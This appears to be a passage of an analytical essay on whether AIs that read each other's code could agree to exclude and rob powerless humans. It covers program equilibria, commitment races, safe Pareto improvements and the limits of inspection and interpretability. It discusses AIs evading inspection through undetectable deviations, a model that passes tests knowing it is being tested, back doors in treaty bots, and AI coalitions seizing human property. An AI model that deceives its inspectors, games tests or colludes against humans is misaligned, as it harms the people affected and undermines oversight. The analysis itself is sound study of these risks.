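- **Unconditional cooperators survive.** Mirror makes up 30 percent, Chivalry 19 percent, and Anti-exploiter, Universalizability and Generous 17 percent each. The other 20.4 percent of starting populations ended here.

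Almost every dictator shares in both outcomes, and total welfare differs by only 0.3 percent. Self-interest thus favours conditional cooperation in this pool, but it can support either treatment of unconditional cooperators.

Protection can last because a dictator gains only 0.68 from each innocent party it robs but loses 3.43 for each protector that stops sharing with it. Robbing innocents therefore benefits the dictator only if they outnumber the protectors by more than about 5.07 to 1. With one protector, the dictator has a slight net loss if it robs five innocents and a net gain if it robs six.

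The ratio depends on the stakes. Among the strategies in the second outcome, Cooperation coalition would take from Chivalry, Anti-exploiter, Universalizability and Generous, and lose only Chivalry's share. It will invade unless that share is worth more than what it gains from all four. Under Glass's payoffs, the share is worth more only if the endowment exceeds about 26 units. With a smaller endowment, only the outcome without Generous is stable.

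These results come from nine strategies that Glass chose. As Glass notes, no strategy is best against every possible opponent, because someone could always write an opponent that recognises it and treats it differently. Adding one strategy could change which outcomes are stable. The results also depend on the judges. When two copies of Mirror meet, the rule "share if the other would share" is satisfied whether both share or both take. The judge chose sharing, partly because it treated reciprocity as a cooperative idea.

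Generous also differs from a powerless human because it gets to be dictator as often as everyone else. Glass considers some potential to be dictator necessary for strategic standing. The humans of 2100 could understand the game and have clear strategies, but they would never get to be dictator.

### A variant with humans who never decide

Glass does not analyse a party that only receives. The following variant, which is not one of Glass's results, adds such a party and keeps the same payoffs. It has N agents and n humans, and only the agents make decisions. Each agent decides once about every other agent and once about every human, with 60 units at stake each time.

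Chivalry as Glass wrote it would not be enough to protect the powerless. It tests how an agent would treat someone whose strategy is always to share. An agent that shared with all AIs and robbed all humans could pass, because it would share with an AI that always shares. The rule has to mention humans, or parties who can't act.

Suppose every agent adopts this rule: share with all humans and with every agent that follows the same rule, and take from any agent that breaks it. Taking from a rule-breaker does not count as breaking the rule, because otherwise the punishers would have to punish each other. Glass points out a similar exemption in the "leading eight", the norms that Ohtsuki and Iwasa found could sustain cooperation through reputation even when people make mistakes.

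The table shows what one agent would gain or lose by changing its policy alone, with 11 agents and 20 humans.

| What the other ten agents do | What the one agent does | Change from taking or sparing | Change from shares received | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect humans | Robs only the humans | +13.5 | −34.3 | −20.8 |
| Protect humans | Robs humans and agents | +20.3 | −34.3 | −14.0 |
| Rob humans, share with each other | Spares the humans | −13.5 | 0 | −13.5 |

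No agent gains by changing its policy alone, so universal protection and universal exclusion are both stable. Under exclusion, an agent that spares humans gives something up and gets nothing in return, so exclusion is stable however many humans there are.

The agents can protect only a limited number of humans. An agent that robs only the humans gains 0.68n and loses 3.43(N − 1), so it benefits only if n exceeds 5.07(N − 1). But once the other agents stop sharing with it, it has no reason to keep sharing with them. If it robs them too, the limit falls to 4.07(N − 1). Eleven agents can therefore protect up to 40 humans, although Glass's ratio alone would suggest 50.

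These limits don't apply to the actual numbers of humans and AIs, because each human in the variant stands for one opportunity to take 60 units. A few rich humans could be as tempting to rob as many poor ones. The relevant comparison is between the total value of robbing humans and the value of continued cooperation among the agents.

The limits also depend on how much the agents benefit from mutual restraint. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, an agent loses 1 by sparing another party and gains 2 by being spared. With those payoffs, protection is stable only if there are fewer than N − 1 humans, or at most nine for 11 agents. If the agents cared only about the total units they collected, each would lose 30 by sharing and gain 30 by receiving a share. Cooperation among the agents would then produce no surplus, and the presence of even one human would make defection the better choice.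 AIs that benefit greatly from trade and peace with each other have more to lose by robbing humans, provided that other AIs would punish them for it.

That willingness to punish may not last. While every agent spares humans, an agent that would punish a robber earns exactly as much as one that would overlook the robbery, so selection does nothing to preserve the punishers. Once an agent robs the humans but offers to keep sharing with other agents, each punisher loses 2.8 by refusing. With 20 humans, an agent loses by robbing them if at least five of the other ten agents would punish it, but gains 2.5 if only four would. A stricter rule could also withhold shares from agents that overlook robberies, but every agent would then also have to check whether each partner would overlook one.

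Agents could also abandon the rule together. With 11 agents and 20 humans, each agent earns 137.4 when all of them protect humans and 150.9 when all of them exclude humans. Switching can benefit agents even if some of the others keep the rule. If seven form a binding pact to rob humans and share with each other, only four agents remain to punish them, and each member gains 2.5. A pact of six would face five punishers, and each member would lose about 0.3.

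## How agents settle on one commitment among many

In the variant with 11 agents and 20 humans, universal protection and universal exclusion were both stable. Games usually have many equilibria once agents can make their policies depend on one another's. To predict whether AIs would exclude humans, we therefore need to know which commitments would last and which of those the AIs would choose.

### The folk theorems

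A folk theorem describes the whole range of outcomes that self-interested players can sustain. Tennenholtz proved one for programs that read each other, showing that a program equilibrium can produce any outcome the players could reach by choosing their actions separately, as long as nobody gets less than their threat point. A player's threat point is the highest payoff the player can secure when all the others try to keep it low. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, A's threat point is 1, because B can defect and A's best reply is to defect too.

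The proof extends CliqueBot to games with any number of players. Everyone submits the same text, which lists what each player should do and how the others should punish each possible deviator. If all the texts match, the programs carry out the plan. If one player submits a different text, the others carry out the punishment listed for that player, who gets no more than the threat point.

Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, add outcomes that require shared randomness. In one of their examples, two players can each fight or relinquish. Each gets 2 if both fight and 0 if both relinquish. If only one fights, the fighter gets 10 and the other gets 0. If they toss a coin to decide who relinquishes, each gets 5 on average, but if they randomise separately, each fighting with the same probability, they can average at most 3.125 each.

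The players can randomize without a trusted coin. Each seals the number 1 or 2 in an envelope, under a contract that says one player gives way if the numbers match and the other gives way if they differ. A player who picks at random makes the odds even, whatever the other picks. With devices like this, commitments can sustain every outcome that gives both players at least their threat points, even though either player may decline to commit. Kalai and colleagues add that the method extends to more players if those who punish a deviator can coordinate their random choices.

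### What a powerless player can secure

Suppose AIs A and B play the same Prisoner's Dilemma, and a human owns two plots of land. A can seize one plot and B the other, and each plot is worth 0.5 to whoever holds it. The human's actions don't affect either AI's payoff.

| Outcome | A | B | Human | Can programs sustain it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AIs spare each other and the human | 2 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
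| The AIs spare each other and rob the human | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | Yes |
| The AIs spare each other, and only A robs the human | 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 | Yes |
| The AIs rob each other and the human | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | Yes |
| The AIs rob each other but spare the human | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
| *Threat point* | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | |

The human's threat point is 0 because the AIs can seize both plots whatever the human does. Any treatment of the human therefore satisfies the theorem's condition, so only the AIs' threat points can rule out an outcome. They rule out the fifth outcome because each AI could guarantee itself 1.5. They would also rule out full protection if each plot were worth more than 1, because an AI could then guarantee itself more by robbing everyone than the 2 it gets by sparing everyone.

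The fourth outcome is an equilibrium even without readable code, and Duclaux and colleagues prove that such outcomes remain equilibria when players submit programs.

So the folk theorems allow exclusion but don't predict it. In the example, both AIs prefer exclusion, since each gets 2.5 if they rob the human together and 2 if they spare the human. But the example specifies in advance which AI can take which plot. In reality the AIs would have to divide everything humans owned, and each would prefer a division that favoured itself. A rule that protects existing owners would avoid this conflict because it leaves them nothing to divide.

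### Reading each other's code and still failing

Like CliqueBot, the programs in Tennenholtz's proof treat a trivially reworded copy as a deviation. Programs that prove or simulate what others will do avoid this problem, but they must still specify which behaviour to look for. Only one action counts as cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but when there are several ways to cooperate, an agent that keeps one agreement may break another.

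*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) illustrates this with two AI assistants that arrange a meeting for the people they work for. The meeting takes place only if both choose the same time slot.

| | B chooses slot 1 | B chooses slot 2 | B chooses slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A chooses slot 1** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **A chooses slot 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
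| **A chooses slot 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each side submits a program that can read the other's code. A could submit "always slot 1", hoping that B's program will give in when it reads this. If A thinks B's program will either give in or always choose slot 2, A expects to do better by insisting on slot 1 than by accepting slot 2, as long as A puts the chance of B giving in above one-third. B can reason the same way about slot 2. If both are that optimistic, both insist and no meeting takes place, even though each program has read the other's code correctly.

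Two AIs could likewise fail to agree on how to divide human property if each submitted a program that accepted only its own preferred division. The programs would detect the disagreement when they read each other, but neither would contain an instruction to compromise.

### Disagreement about what is fair

A shared standard of fairness could tell both agents which outcome to choose. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens when agents follow different standards. In one of its games, two players must agree on either an option that gives them 4 and 1 or one that gives them 2 each. Three familiar principles each recommend a different choice.

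| Principle | What it maximises | Recommendation | Expected payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | The sum of the payoffs | The first option | 4, 1 |
| Egalitarian | The smaller payoff | The second option | 2, 2 |
| Nash | The product of the payoffs | A fair coin toss between the two | 3, 1.5 |

Principles can still rule out some agreements. If one option gave the two players 15 and 10 and the other gave them 1 and 11, no impartial principle would favour the second. If the options gave them 3 and 2 or 2 and 3, all impartial principles would recommend a fair coin toss. Stastny and colleagues note that a symmetric game like this gives the players a natural focal point, which an asymmetric game may lack. AIs that differed in power, or in how much use they had for land, would be in an asymmetric game.

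Stastny and colleagues also ran experiments with learning agents. One type learns a policy that maximises a chosen measure of welfare, and punishes a partner that departs from that policy. Such agents can cooperate when their measures agree, but two agents trained on conflicting measures may each treat the other as a cheat. Agents that could follow more than one measure cooperated significantly more often. However, a partner can exploit an agent that accepts many measures by insisting on the one that suits the partner best.

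### Races to commit first

An agent can avoid making concessions by committing first. In Chicken, a driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, but if both drivers do this at once, they crash. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that agents who care only about consequences have an incentive to commit as early as possible, before they have thought carefully or learned much about each other.

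In such a race, what each agent knows when it commits matters more than the actual time at which it commits. An AI that reads its rival's commitment while still free to choose will give in if resisting would leave it worse off. It might have done better by committing before it looked. Readable code therefore encourages agents to commit early, as well as making cooperation possible.

In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each commit to punishing bullies, but one defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution and the other as demanding more than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Suppose A and B want to divide 100 units of human land and get nothing if they fail to agree. A can use all of it, but B can use only 50 units. The Nash solution maximises the product of their gains, which gives each of them 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it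 could hope for, so A gets about 67 and B gets about 33. If A has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, each regards the other's demand as bullying. Kokotajlo imagines such a pair meeting years later and fighting an all-out war.

He doesn't claim this is the likely outcome, and he is unsure how big a problem commitment races are. Agents that foresee the danger have a reason to wait, but waiting can leave them vulnerable to those who don't. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes a more mundane route to conflict, in which two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a resource before either can verify what the other has done.

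A commitment race could also protect humans. In the example with two plots, suppose A cares about the human and commits first to sparing B only if B spares both A and the human. B gets 2 by complying and at most 1.5 otherwise, so it complies. If B had already committed to robbing the human whatever A did, A's threat would come too late to change B's behaviour, and the two AIs would fight.

### Making disagreement less costly

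Agents that can't agree on how to divide something may still agree to limit the harm if they fail to reach a deal. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) imagine two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each lets an expert commission decide whether to send an army to claim it, and if both armies are sent, the result is a devastating war.

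The countries instead tell their commissions to send only a political leader, but to treat a clash between the two leaders as if it were as bad as a war. The commissions then face the same strategic problem as before, so they have no reason to bargain differently. But if both demand the desert, nobody dies. This is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. It is "safe" because it doesn't depend on predicting how the commissions would have bargained. Each country's instruction applies only if the other gives a matching one, since otherwise a country that kept its army could take advantage of the other.

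In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) explain why safe Pareto improvements can succeed where the folk theorems are of little help. Suppose two players in Chicken could agree to toss a coin to decide who swerves. If each expects the other to swerve anyway, neither will accept. They would first have to agree on what would happen without an agreement. In one of the paper's own examples, the players combine binding promises and payments to move every payoff halfway towards 5. Each player then gets −2 instead of −9 from a crash, and 3 instead of 1 from swerving while the other drives on. Both players should welcome the change whatever they expect, but it leaves them as uncertain as before about who will swerve. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) calls the choice between equilibria "an unsolved and arguably unsolvable problem".

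Agents may also disagree about which safe improvement to adopt. DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution using programs that can renegotiate. Each program works out what would happen if both followed their original instructions. If the result would be wasteful, each program announces a set of better outcomes that it would accept, and they choose one that is in both sets. If the sets don't overlap, the programs follow their original instructions.

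In the scheduling example, A can safely add slot 3 to its set. B would get 1 from slot 3, no more than it would get by giving in to slot 1, so the offer gives B no incentive to hold out. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, players will always be willing to offer this much. Each player then gets at least its payoff from the efficient outcome it likes least. An outcome is efficient if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. In this example, each player gets at least 1, so the meeting takes place.

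If two AIs are disputing human property, the efficient outcome each likes least is probably the one where its rival takes everything without a fight. The result would therefore spare them a war but wouldn't guarantee either a share. It also assumes that agents choose their programs independently, can verify how others would have responded to different programs, and don't expect others to punish them for offering to renegotiate. DiGiovanni's agenda lists all three assumptions as topics for further research.

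Even programs that renegotiate need a common rule for picking an outcome when their sets of acceptable outcomes have more than one in common. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that neither player needs to care which rule they use, since each can adjust its set to get the same result under another rule. But both must use the same rule, just as they must use compatible programming languages. This is a pure coordination problem, the kind in which people find focal points most useful.

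Safe improvements could make humans less secure. Suppose two AIs could seize human property worth 20. They see an 80 percent chance of dividing it evenly and a 20 percent chance of a war in which each would lose 60. Each expects to lose 4, so they leave the property alone. If they can replace the war with a fair lottery for the whole prize, each expects to gain 10. The lottery is better for both AIs however they would have divided the property, but it removes their reason to leave the humans' property alone.

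### What talking to each other changes

So far, agents have mostly had to choose their programs without discussing them. AIs could presumably talk first, which is the best reply to the claim that they still need something obvious to agree on. Kalai and colleagues imagine an estate agent's office with an unlimited supply of contracts, where a sale goes through only if the buyer and seller sign the same one. The two would be unlikely to pick the same contract without communicating, but they probably will if they can talk, even if what they say isn't binding.

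An AI could draft a protection clause of any length, with definitions, exceptions and a procedure for doubtful cases, and send it to the others, who would need to accept it only once. Nobody would have to guess the clause beforehand or find it natural afterwards, just as companies sign contracts that no outsider could have predicted. Talking also removes the problem of wording, because the AIs can all copy the same text. It should settle pure coordination problems too, such as which rule to use for choosing among acceptable outcomes, because no AI has a reason to reject a proposal when all the options are equally good for it.

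Conflicts of interest are harder to resolve by talking, because each AI can propose the clause that suits it best and announce that it will accept nothing less. Schelling thought that focal points matter in this kind of open bargaining too. *Focal points in experimental bargaining games* traces part of his case to an argument that works backwards from a deadline. Suppose two AIs must divide some property by midnight, and both know that if they are still arguing at the last moment, each will have to name a division without hearing the other's choice. If both also know that they would then name an equal split, neither has a reason to accept less than half earlier, so they agree on the same equal split they would have chosen without talking.

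The argument works only if there is a deadline and both AIs expect the same division to prevail when it arrives. If A expects shares in proportion to power and B expects equal shares, the argument doesn't predict what they will agree on. An AI that can bind itself early may also avoid having to guess at the deadline. Schelling's claim is therefore more plausible for AIs of similar strength with an obvious way to divide the property than for AIs that each have a different claim to the larger share. But it doesn't depend on poor communication, since Friedman's two farmers could talk as much as they liked and still needed the stream to settle on a division.

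### Which jobs of salience remain

An obvious line helps people choose a norm, recognise breaches together, and resist small changes. Binding commitments can greatly reduce the need for an obvious line in recognising breaches. The two governments in the sanctions example could enforce even a limit of 1 percent if they bound themselves to act on pooled estimates. AIs could enforce an equally arbitrary limit, or a complicated definition of who counts as human, if their programs worked from the same evidence.

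Commitments can also do the third job for as long as they bind. An exception for the Falklands might have left others wondering which territory Britain would give up next. If a program contains one exception and no way to add another, its readers can see that no more will follow. Assadi's doubts about a rule that excludes humans therefore apply much less to AIs that can bind themselves in this way, because the rule wouldn't have to look natural to survive.

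Agents still have to reach an agreement, although agents that can talk have to do it only once. The fourth premise, that the line between the protected and the excluded need not be obvious because every member can read the clause, is therefore right about keeping an agreement but not about reaching one. AIs that start with a common property system can let all existing owners, including humans, keep what they own without negotiating. To exclude humans, they have to agree on who will get what humans own.

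This favours humans only when agreeing on a division is difficult. Two AIs of equal strength that both want land might settle on half each within seconds. A hundred AIs with different strengths and different uses for the land might argue for much longer, and risk losing more in a fight than the land is worth. The larger the humans' share of the economy, the more the AIs would gain by finding a division they could all accept.

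## What inspecting another agent can establish

Each AI has to be sure that the others will keep to whatever clause they settle on. In the earlier examples, programs received each other's exact code, and every player ran the code it had shown. Real AIs may see each other only partially, and an AI may run something other than what it shows.

### Partial transparency

Duclaux and colleagues extend program games to agents with a partial view of each other. Each program receives a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. This belief assigns a probability to every program the opponent might have submitted. The opponent's actual program determines the belief, but several programs may produce the same belief. Transparency is full if the belief always identifies the right program with certainty, and absent if the belief is the same whatever the opponent submits. Many real cases lie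 in between. An AI might be able to question another AI without seeing its weights (the numbers that determine how a neural network behaves), or might know only which company made the other AI.

A partial view of another agent's program is enough to support cooperation only if the agent can't hide a switch to defection. Suppose A and B have submitted programs that cooperate with each other, so each gets 2. A then replaces its program with one that looks the same to B but defects. B's program receives the same belief as before and still cooperates, so A gets 3. If A can make this switch, mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, however much else B can see.

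Duclaux and colleagues turn this into a theorem. A player has "undetectable deviations" if, for any program it might submit and any belief that program might receive, it could substitute one that looks identical to the opponent and takes whatever action the player wants. If both players have undetectable deviations, the pure equilibria of the program game, in which nobody chooses programs at random, have exactly the same outcomes as the pure Nash equilibria of the ordinary game. The proof is short:

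1. Take a pure equilibrium of the program game, and suppose that A could do better by acting differently while B's action stayed the same.
2. A could then substitute an identical-looking program that takes the better action.
3. B's belief would not change, so B's action wouldn't either, and A would gain. This contradicts the assumption that A was already in equilibrium.
4. Each player's action must therefore be a best reply to the other's, which makes the outcome a Nash equilibrium of the ordinary game.
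5. Conversely, programs that always play their parts in a Nash equilibrium remain in equilibrium whatever they can see.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, only mutual defection is left.

One unreadable player is enough to make both players defect. The proof treats the players separately, so if only A can deviate undetected, A's action must still be its best reply, which is to defect. B would get 0 by cooperating with a defector, so B defects too. An AI that anyone can read but that cannot read its partner is therefore no better placed to achieve cooperation than one in the ordinary game.

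The theorem also limits what an AI can learn by testing another. If B sees only how A's program behaves in a set of trials, A can behave well in those and differently everywhere else. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that testing deters cheating only if the tested program can't tell a trial from a real interaction.

### How much transparency is enough?

An inspection can support cooperation even if it misses some cheats and rejects some honest AIs. Suppose AIs cooperate only with those that pass inspection, and 90 percent of honest AIs pass. With the usual payoffs, an honest AI that meets another starts with 1, gives up 1 in 90 percent of cases and gains 2 in 90 percent, for an average of 1.9. An AI that only pretends to be honest keeps its 1 and gains 2 whenever its disguise works. It averages 1.2 if the disguise works 10 percent of the time, and does better than an honest AI only if it works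 more than 45 percent of the time. But a capable cheat would use the best disguise it could find, so an inspection's success against ordinary programs may be weak evidence that it would catch that cheat.

Duclaux and colleagues looked for similar thresholds in simulations. Players chose from eight programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot and programs that always cooperate or always defect. The payoffs were 3, 2, 0 and −1, which makes mutual defection worse, relative to mutual cooperation, than in the version used here. The simulations varied two quantities:

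- **Transparency** is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the available clues remove.
- **Caution** is the probability a program must assign to opponents it would cooperate with before it cooperates.

Some clues made programs look alike if they behaved alike, and others did so if their code was similar. At a caution of 0.5, full cooperation became an equilibrium at a transparency of 0.14 with clues about behaviour and 0.07 with clues about code. At a caution of 0.8 with clues about behaviour, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population in which successful programs spread reached it. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency.

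We can't infer from these thresholds how well real AIs must understand each other. The players could choose only from the eight programs, so none could write a new one to imitate DupocBot and then defect. DupocBot also loses its guarantee against exploitation when it has to act on a belief about its opponent, because the actual opponent may not be one of the programs it expects to cooperate. The sharp thresholds also depend on an assumption about an open question in logic. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but without a single threshold.

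That open question also affects agents with complete access to each other's code. Suppose DupocBot, which cooperates only if it finds a short enough proof that the other program will cooperate, meets a program that defects if its own proof search of the same length succeeds and cooperates if it fails. To predict cooperation, DupocBot must prove that the other program's search will fail. Duclaux and colleagues show that such a proof can take longer than the search itself, and they don't know whether it would fit within DupocBot's limit. If it doesn't, DupocBot defects against a program that would have cooperated. Requiring members to punish robbers can create the same problem, since a conditional cooperator typically punishes when it fails to find a proof of cooperation. An AI may therefore need a much longer search to confirm that an ally will punish than to confirm that it will cooperate.

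### Reading ordinary code

The first open tournament in which arbitrary programs received each other's source code took place in 2013 on the forum LessWrong. Glass recounts that attempts to analyze the code failed so thoroughly that the top three programs were ones that ignored it and played randomly. A second tournament, in 2014, gave every program a safe built-in way to simulate its opponent.

Glass considers it hopeless in practice to prove how a general program written by an adversary will behave. AI has made proofs about small, cooperative programs much easier to produce. Over about two months, Duclaux and colleagues had AI agents write most of the roughly 159,000 lines of Lean used to check their results. But they had designed or selected their programs for analysis, and nobody had tried to make the programs' code confusing.

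Glass expects that a practical entrant today would send the opponent's code to an AI agent and act on the agent's summary, a design that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner studied in 2025. The language models that judged the Open-Strategy Dictator Game agreed closely, which suggests that such summaries can be consistent. But that game removes the main danger, which is that a strategy's text could mislead readers about what the strategy does, because the judge decides what the strategy does from the same text that the other players read.

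### Reading neural networks

Today's AIs are mostly neural networks, whose behaviour comes from billions of learned weights. Assadi calls them "opaque even to themselves" and thinks they are more like brains than like formally verifiable software. He isn't sure that sharing weights would give AIs an advantage over humans, whose brains others can scan.

An agent can have full access to a network without understanding it. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, an introduction to interpretability research, explains that the person running a network can see every neuron, every connection and which neurons are active at any moment. Researchers try to use this information to work out what the network is doing. In 2023 they had some success in matching combinations of neurons to concepts, but different teams later produced different maps of the same AI.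 Attempts to detect lies with these maps generally did no better than simpler methods. If two AIs using such maps reached different conclusions about a third, they might fail to act together against it.

In an October 2026 essay, Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire argued that neural networks are much easier to read than most researchers had thought. For example, he thinks an often-cited neuron in an image model detects pointed shapes. It responds to both foxes' faces and the fronts of cars, which had looked like an arbitrary mixture. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in 2023 he could interpret only 1.7 percent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. He now estimates that about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. His estimate for a newer model, Qwen3-32B, is about 90 percent, according to *I Can See Everything*,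 a commentary on the essay. He found similar results in models with trillions of parameters.

Goodfire also reported that removing the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations in one kind of model raised its error by only 2.9 percent, which suggests that a reader could concentrate on a small part of the network at a time. But testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the leading labs knows whether the methods work on their unpublished designs.

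An AI might have a description of every neuron in its partner and still not know whether the partner will keep a promise. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind worries that no one can guarantee a complete picture of what each neuron does. For example, a neuron that responds to pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one that responds to socks. To be sure of its partner, an AI has to rule out every such combination, including any that the partner has deliberately hidden.

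A reader may also find patterns that mean nothing. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" that seemed to predict the people's emotions, because they had made so many comparisons that some matched by chance. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several popular methods give plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives and state how uncertain it is. An AI that found "honesty" in another's weights would need to do the same.

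The largest interpretability research groups have become less ambitious about fully explaining how neural networks work. Google DeepMind's team turned from reverse-engineering networks to more immediate safety problems, as Smith and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. A year later, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic away from trying to understand networks' mechanisms fully. Tools that translate a network's internal activity into text have proved more practical, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Reading what a model writes is also becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

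*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents one of these translation tools, which uses two language models. One describes an internal state in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the state from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the state, but training does not directly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy to understand. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Such a model might pass its tests and behave differently afterwards, which is the weakness of testing that the theorem identifies.

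AIs that read each other's code imperfectly can still have the fear that Assadi relies on. The witness described earlier believed that 20 percent of AIs would rob anyone weaker and 10 percent would rob only humans. This witness might inspect another AI that passes and later robs a human. If 90 percent of AIs that are safe for the witness would pass, along with 10 percent of dangerous ones, the witness estimates a 3 percent chance that the other AI is dangerous to it before the robbery and an 18 percent chance after. With error rates of 1 percent, the figures are 0.3 and 2 percent. AIs therefore need very accurate inspection to watch a peer rob humans without becoming much more wary of it.

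### Substitutes for reading the whole mind

Understanding an AI's weights is useless if the AI runs different ones. A could show B an honest network, let B examine it for as long as B liked, and then use another network to act. B could not detect whether A had deviated from what the first network would do, so the two would be back in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma.

Hardware attestation is meant to prevent this substitution. The manufacturer puts a secret key in a chip. When the chip loads a network, it computes a short fingerprint of the weights and signs it with the key. B checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the weights it inspected. If they match, B learns that the chip loaded those weights, but not how they will behave or what A is running on other chips. A could keep an honest copy of itself on the attested chip and send a different version to rob B. B also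 has to trust the manufacturer and believe that A, which physically holds the chip, has not extracted the key.

AIs could also keep their weights private and negotiate through short programs that everyone can read. An honest AI has a strong reason to make such a program clear. Under Glass's payoffs, a strategy loses about five times as much when another player misreads it and refuses to share with it as when it shares with the wrong recipient.

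The program can enforce an agreement only through what it controls, such as payments or a deposit. It can't stop its author from sending an army. Suppose an AI could gain 10 by breaking an agreement and would keep the gain even if caught. If it had a 50 percent chance of being caught and forfeiting its deposit, the deposit would need to be more than 20 to deter it. If the agreement protected everything a rival owned, the necessary deposit might exceed what the AI could afford.

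A treaty bot, an AI that the parties build together to enforce an agreement, could have power of its own. The parties would need to understand only the bot, which they could design to be as simple as possible. Assadi warns that one party might hide a back door in the bot while building it, and that less sophisticated parties might be unable to design or inspect it.

A back door in the bot is especially dangerous because the bot has power of its own. Suppose two AIs with powers of 4 and 3 have removed the humans, and the stronger has promised to spare the weaker. To enforce this promise, the bot and the weaker AI must together have more power than the stronger AI, so the bot needs more than 1 unit. If the stronger AI has a back door into the bot, it controls that power too.

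### When only the strong can read the weak

More capable agents can use all these methods more easily. Glass's paper opens with two species meeting in deep space, where the more advanced one can study the other closely enough to accurately understand how it decides. The same inequality could exist between AIs of different abilities.

Suppose AIs come in ten levels of ability, with humans at level 0, and each agent can read any agent no more than two levels above it. An AI at level 7 can check promises made by AIs at levels 8 and 9, but not by those at level 10. A level 10 AI could read the level 7 AI and still deceive it, so the two would both defect in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

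A group whose members can all read one another can span only three levels, such as 8 to 10. Its lower edge is arbitrary, because the AIs just outside are almost as capable as those just inside. Whether an AI can verify a promise also depends on who made it, so "those who can verify" isn't a fixed set of agents. A norm that protected only agents that can verify would be as fragile as one based on any other threshold.

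The strongest AIs could avoid this problem by naming the protected agents or by including every AI. But the fourth premise is that a clause needs no obvious line because every member can read it, and a level 3 AI couldn't read the level 10 AIs' programs well enough to know whether they protected it. It would have to judge them by their conduct, and a breach of an obvious norm, such as general property rights, would warn it more clearly than a breach of a complicated one. If it saw them rob humans, it would have good reason to worry, because humans can verify almost as much as it can.

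Strong AIs have an incentive to reassure weaker AIs, but not powerless humans. If a level 10 AI and a level 7 AI both defect, each gets 1, whereas each would get 2 if both cooperated. The stronger AI should therefore be willing to give up as much as 1 to make its promise readable, perhaps through a simple program with a deposit. It gains nothing by making a promise readable to a powerless human, whose cooperation is worth nothing to it. The weakest AIs can verify about as much as humans can, but they still have something to offer. Once they don't, they will be in the same position as humans.

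### Could humans verify through others?

Humans can rely on AIs they trust to inspect the ones they can't understand, just as most people rely on auditors to check a company's accounts. In the example with ten levels, humans can read a level 2 AI. If they find it honest, they can ask it to inspect a level 4 AI, and so on, reaching level 10 in five inspections. If each inspection is right 90 percent of the time and the errors are independent, all five are right 59 percent of the time. If each is right 99 percent of the time, all five are right 95 percent of the time. A level 1 AI would also need five inspections to reach level 10, so it could be no more certain of the result than humans.

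However, the errors may not be independent. AIs built on the same model could share a blind spot, and an inspector might share the interests of the AI it inspects. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tool has a similar dependence, since both of its language models start as copies of the model they explain. The researchers reduced this dependence by checking the tool's output with other methods. They also tested AI investigators on a model deliberately trained to misbehave. Investigators with the tool did better than those without it, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data.

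Some substitutes may need less trust. A human with an ordinary computer can check a chip's signature, even if the network on the chip is far too complex to understand. Humans could also help build a treaty bot while they still had bargaining power, and have several independent AIs check it for back doors. If strong AIs had already built such systems to reassure weaker ones, letting humans use them would take little extra effort. AIs that wanted to exclude humans would then need a rule that named humans as a class, because inability to verify would no longer set humans apart.

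Better inspection would help humans only when an AI had a reason to promise them something, as in the coalition with powers of 4, 3 and 2. Humans would also need access to the AI's internal activity. Anthropic's auditors can read Claude's because the company has the model's weights and runs it on computers it can monitor, but in 2100 humans might need the AIs' permission.

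## Whether commitments last when power shifts

An inspection shows only what an agent is like at the time. If AI B reads AI A's weights and matches their fingerprint to the one from A's chip, B knows what that chip is running now. But A's next upgrade will have different weights, and A may eventually hand over to a successor that nobody has designed yet. The premise that excluding humans gives no member reason to think it will be next depends on these later versions too, because B may be strong when the AIs exclude the humans and weak ten years later.

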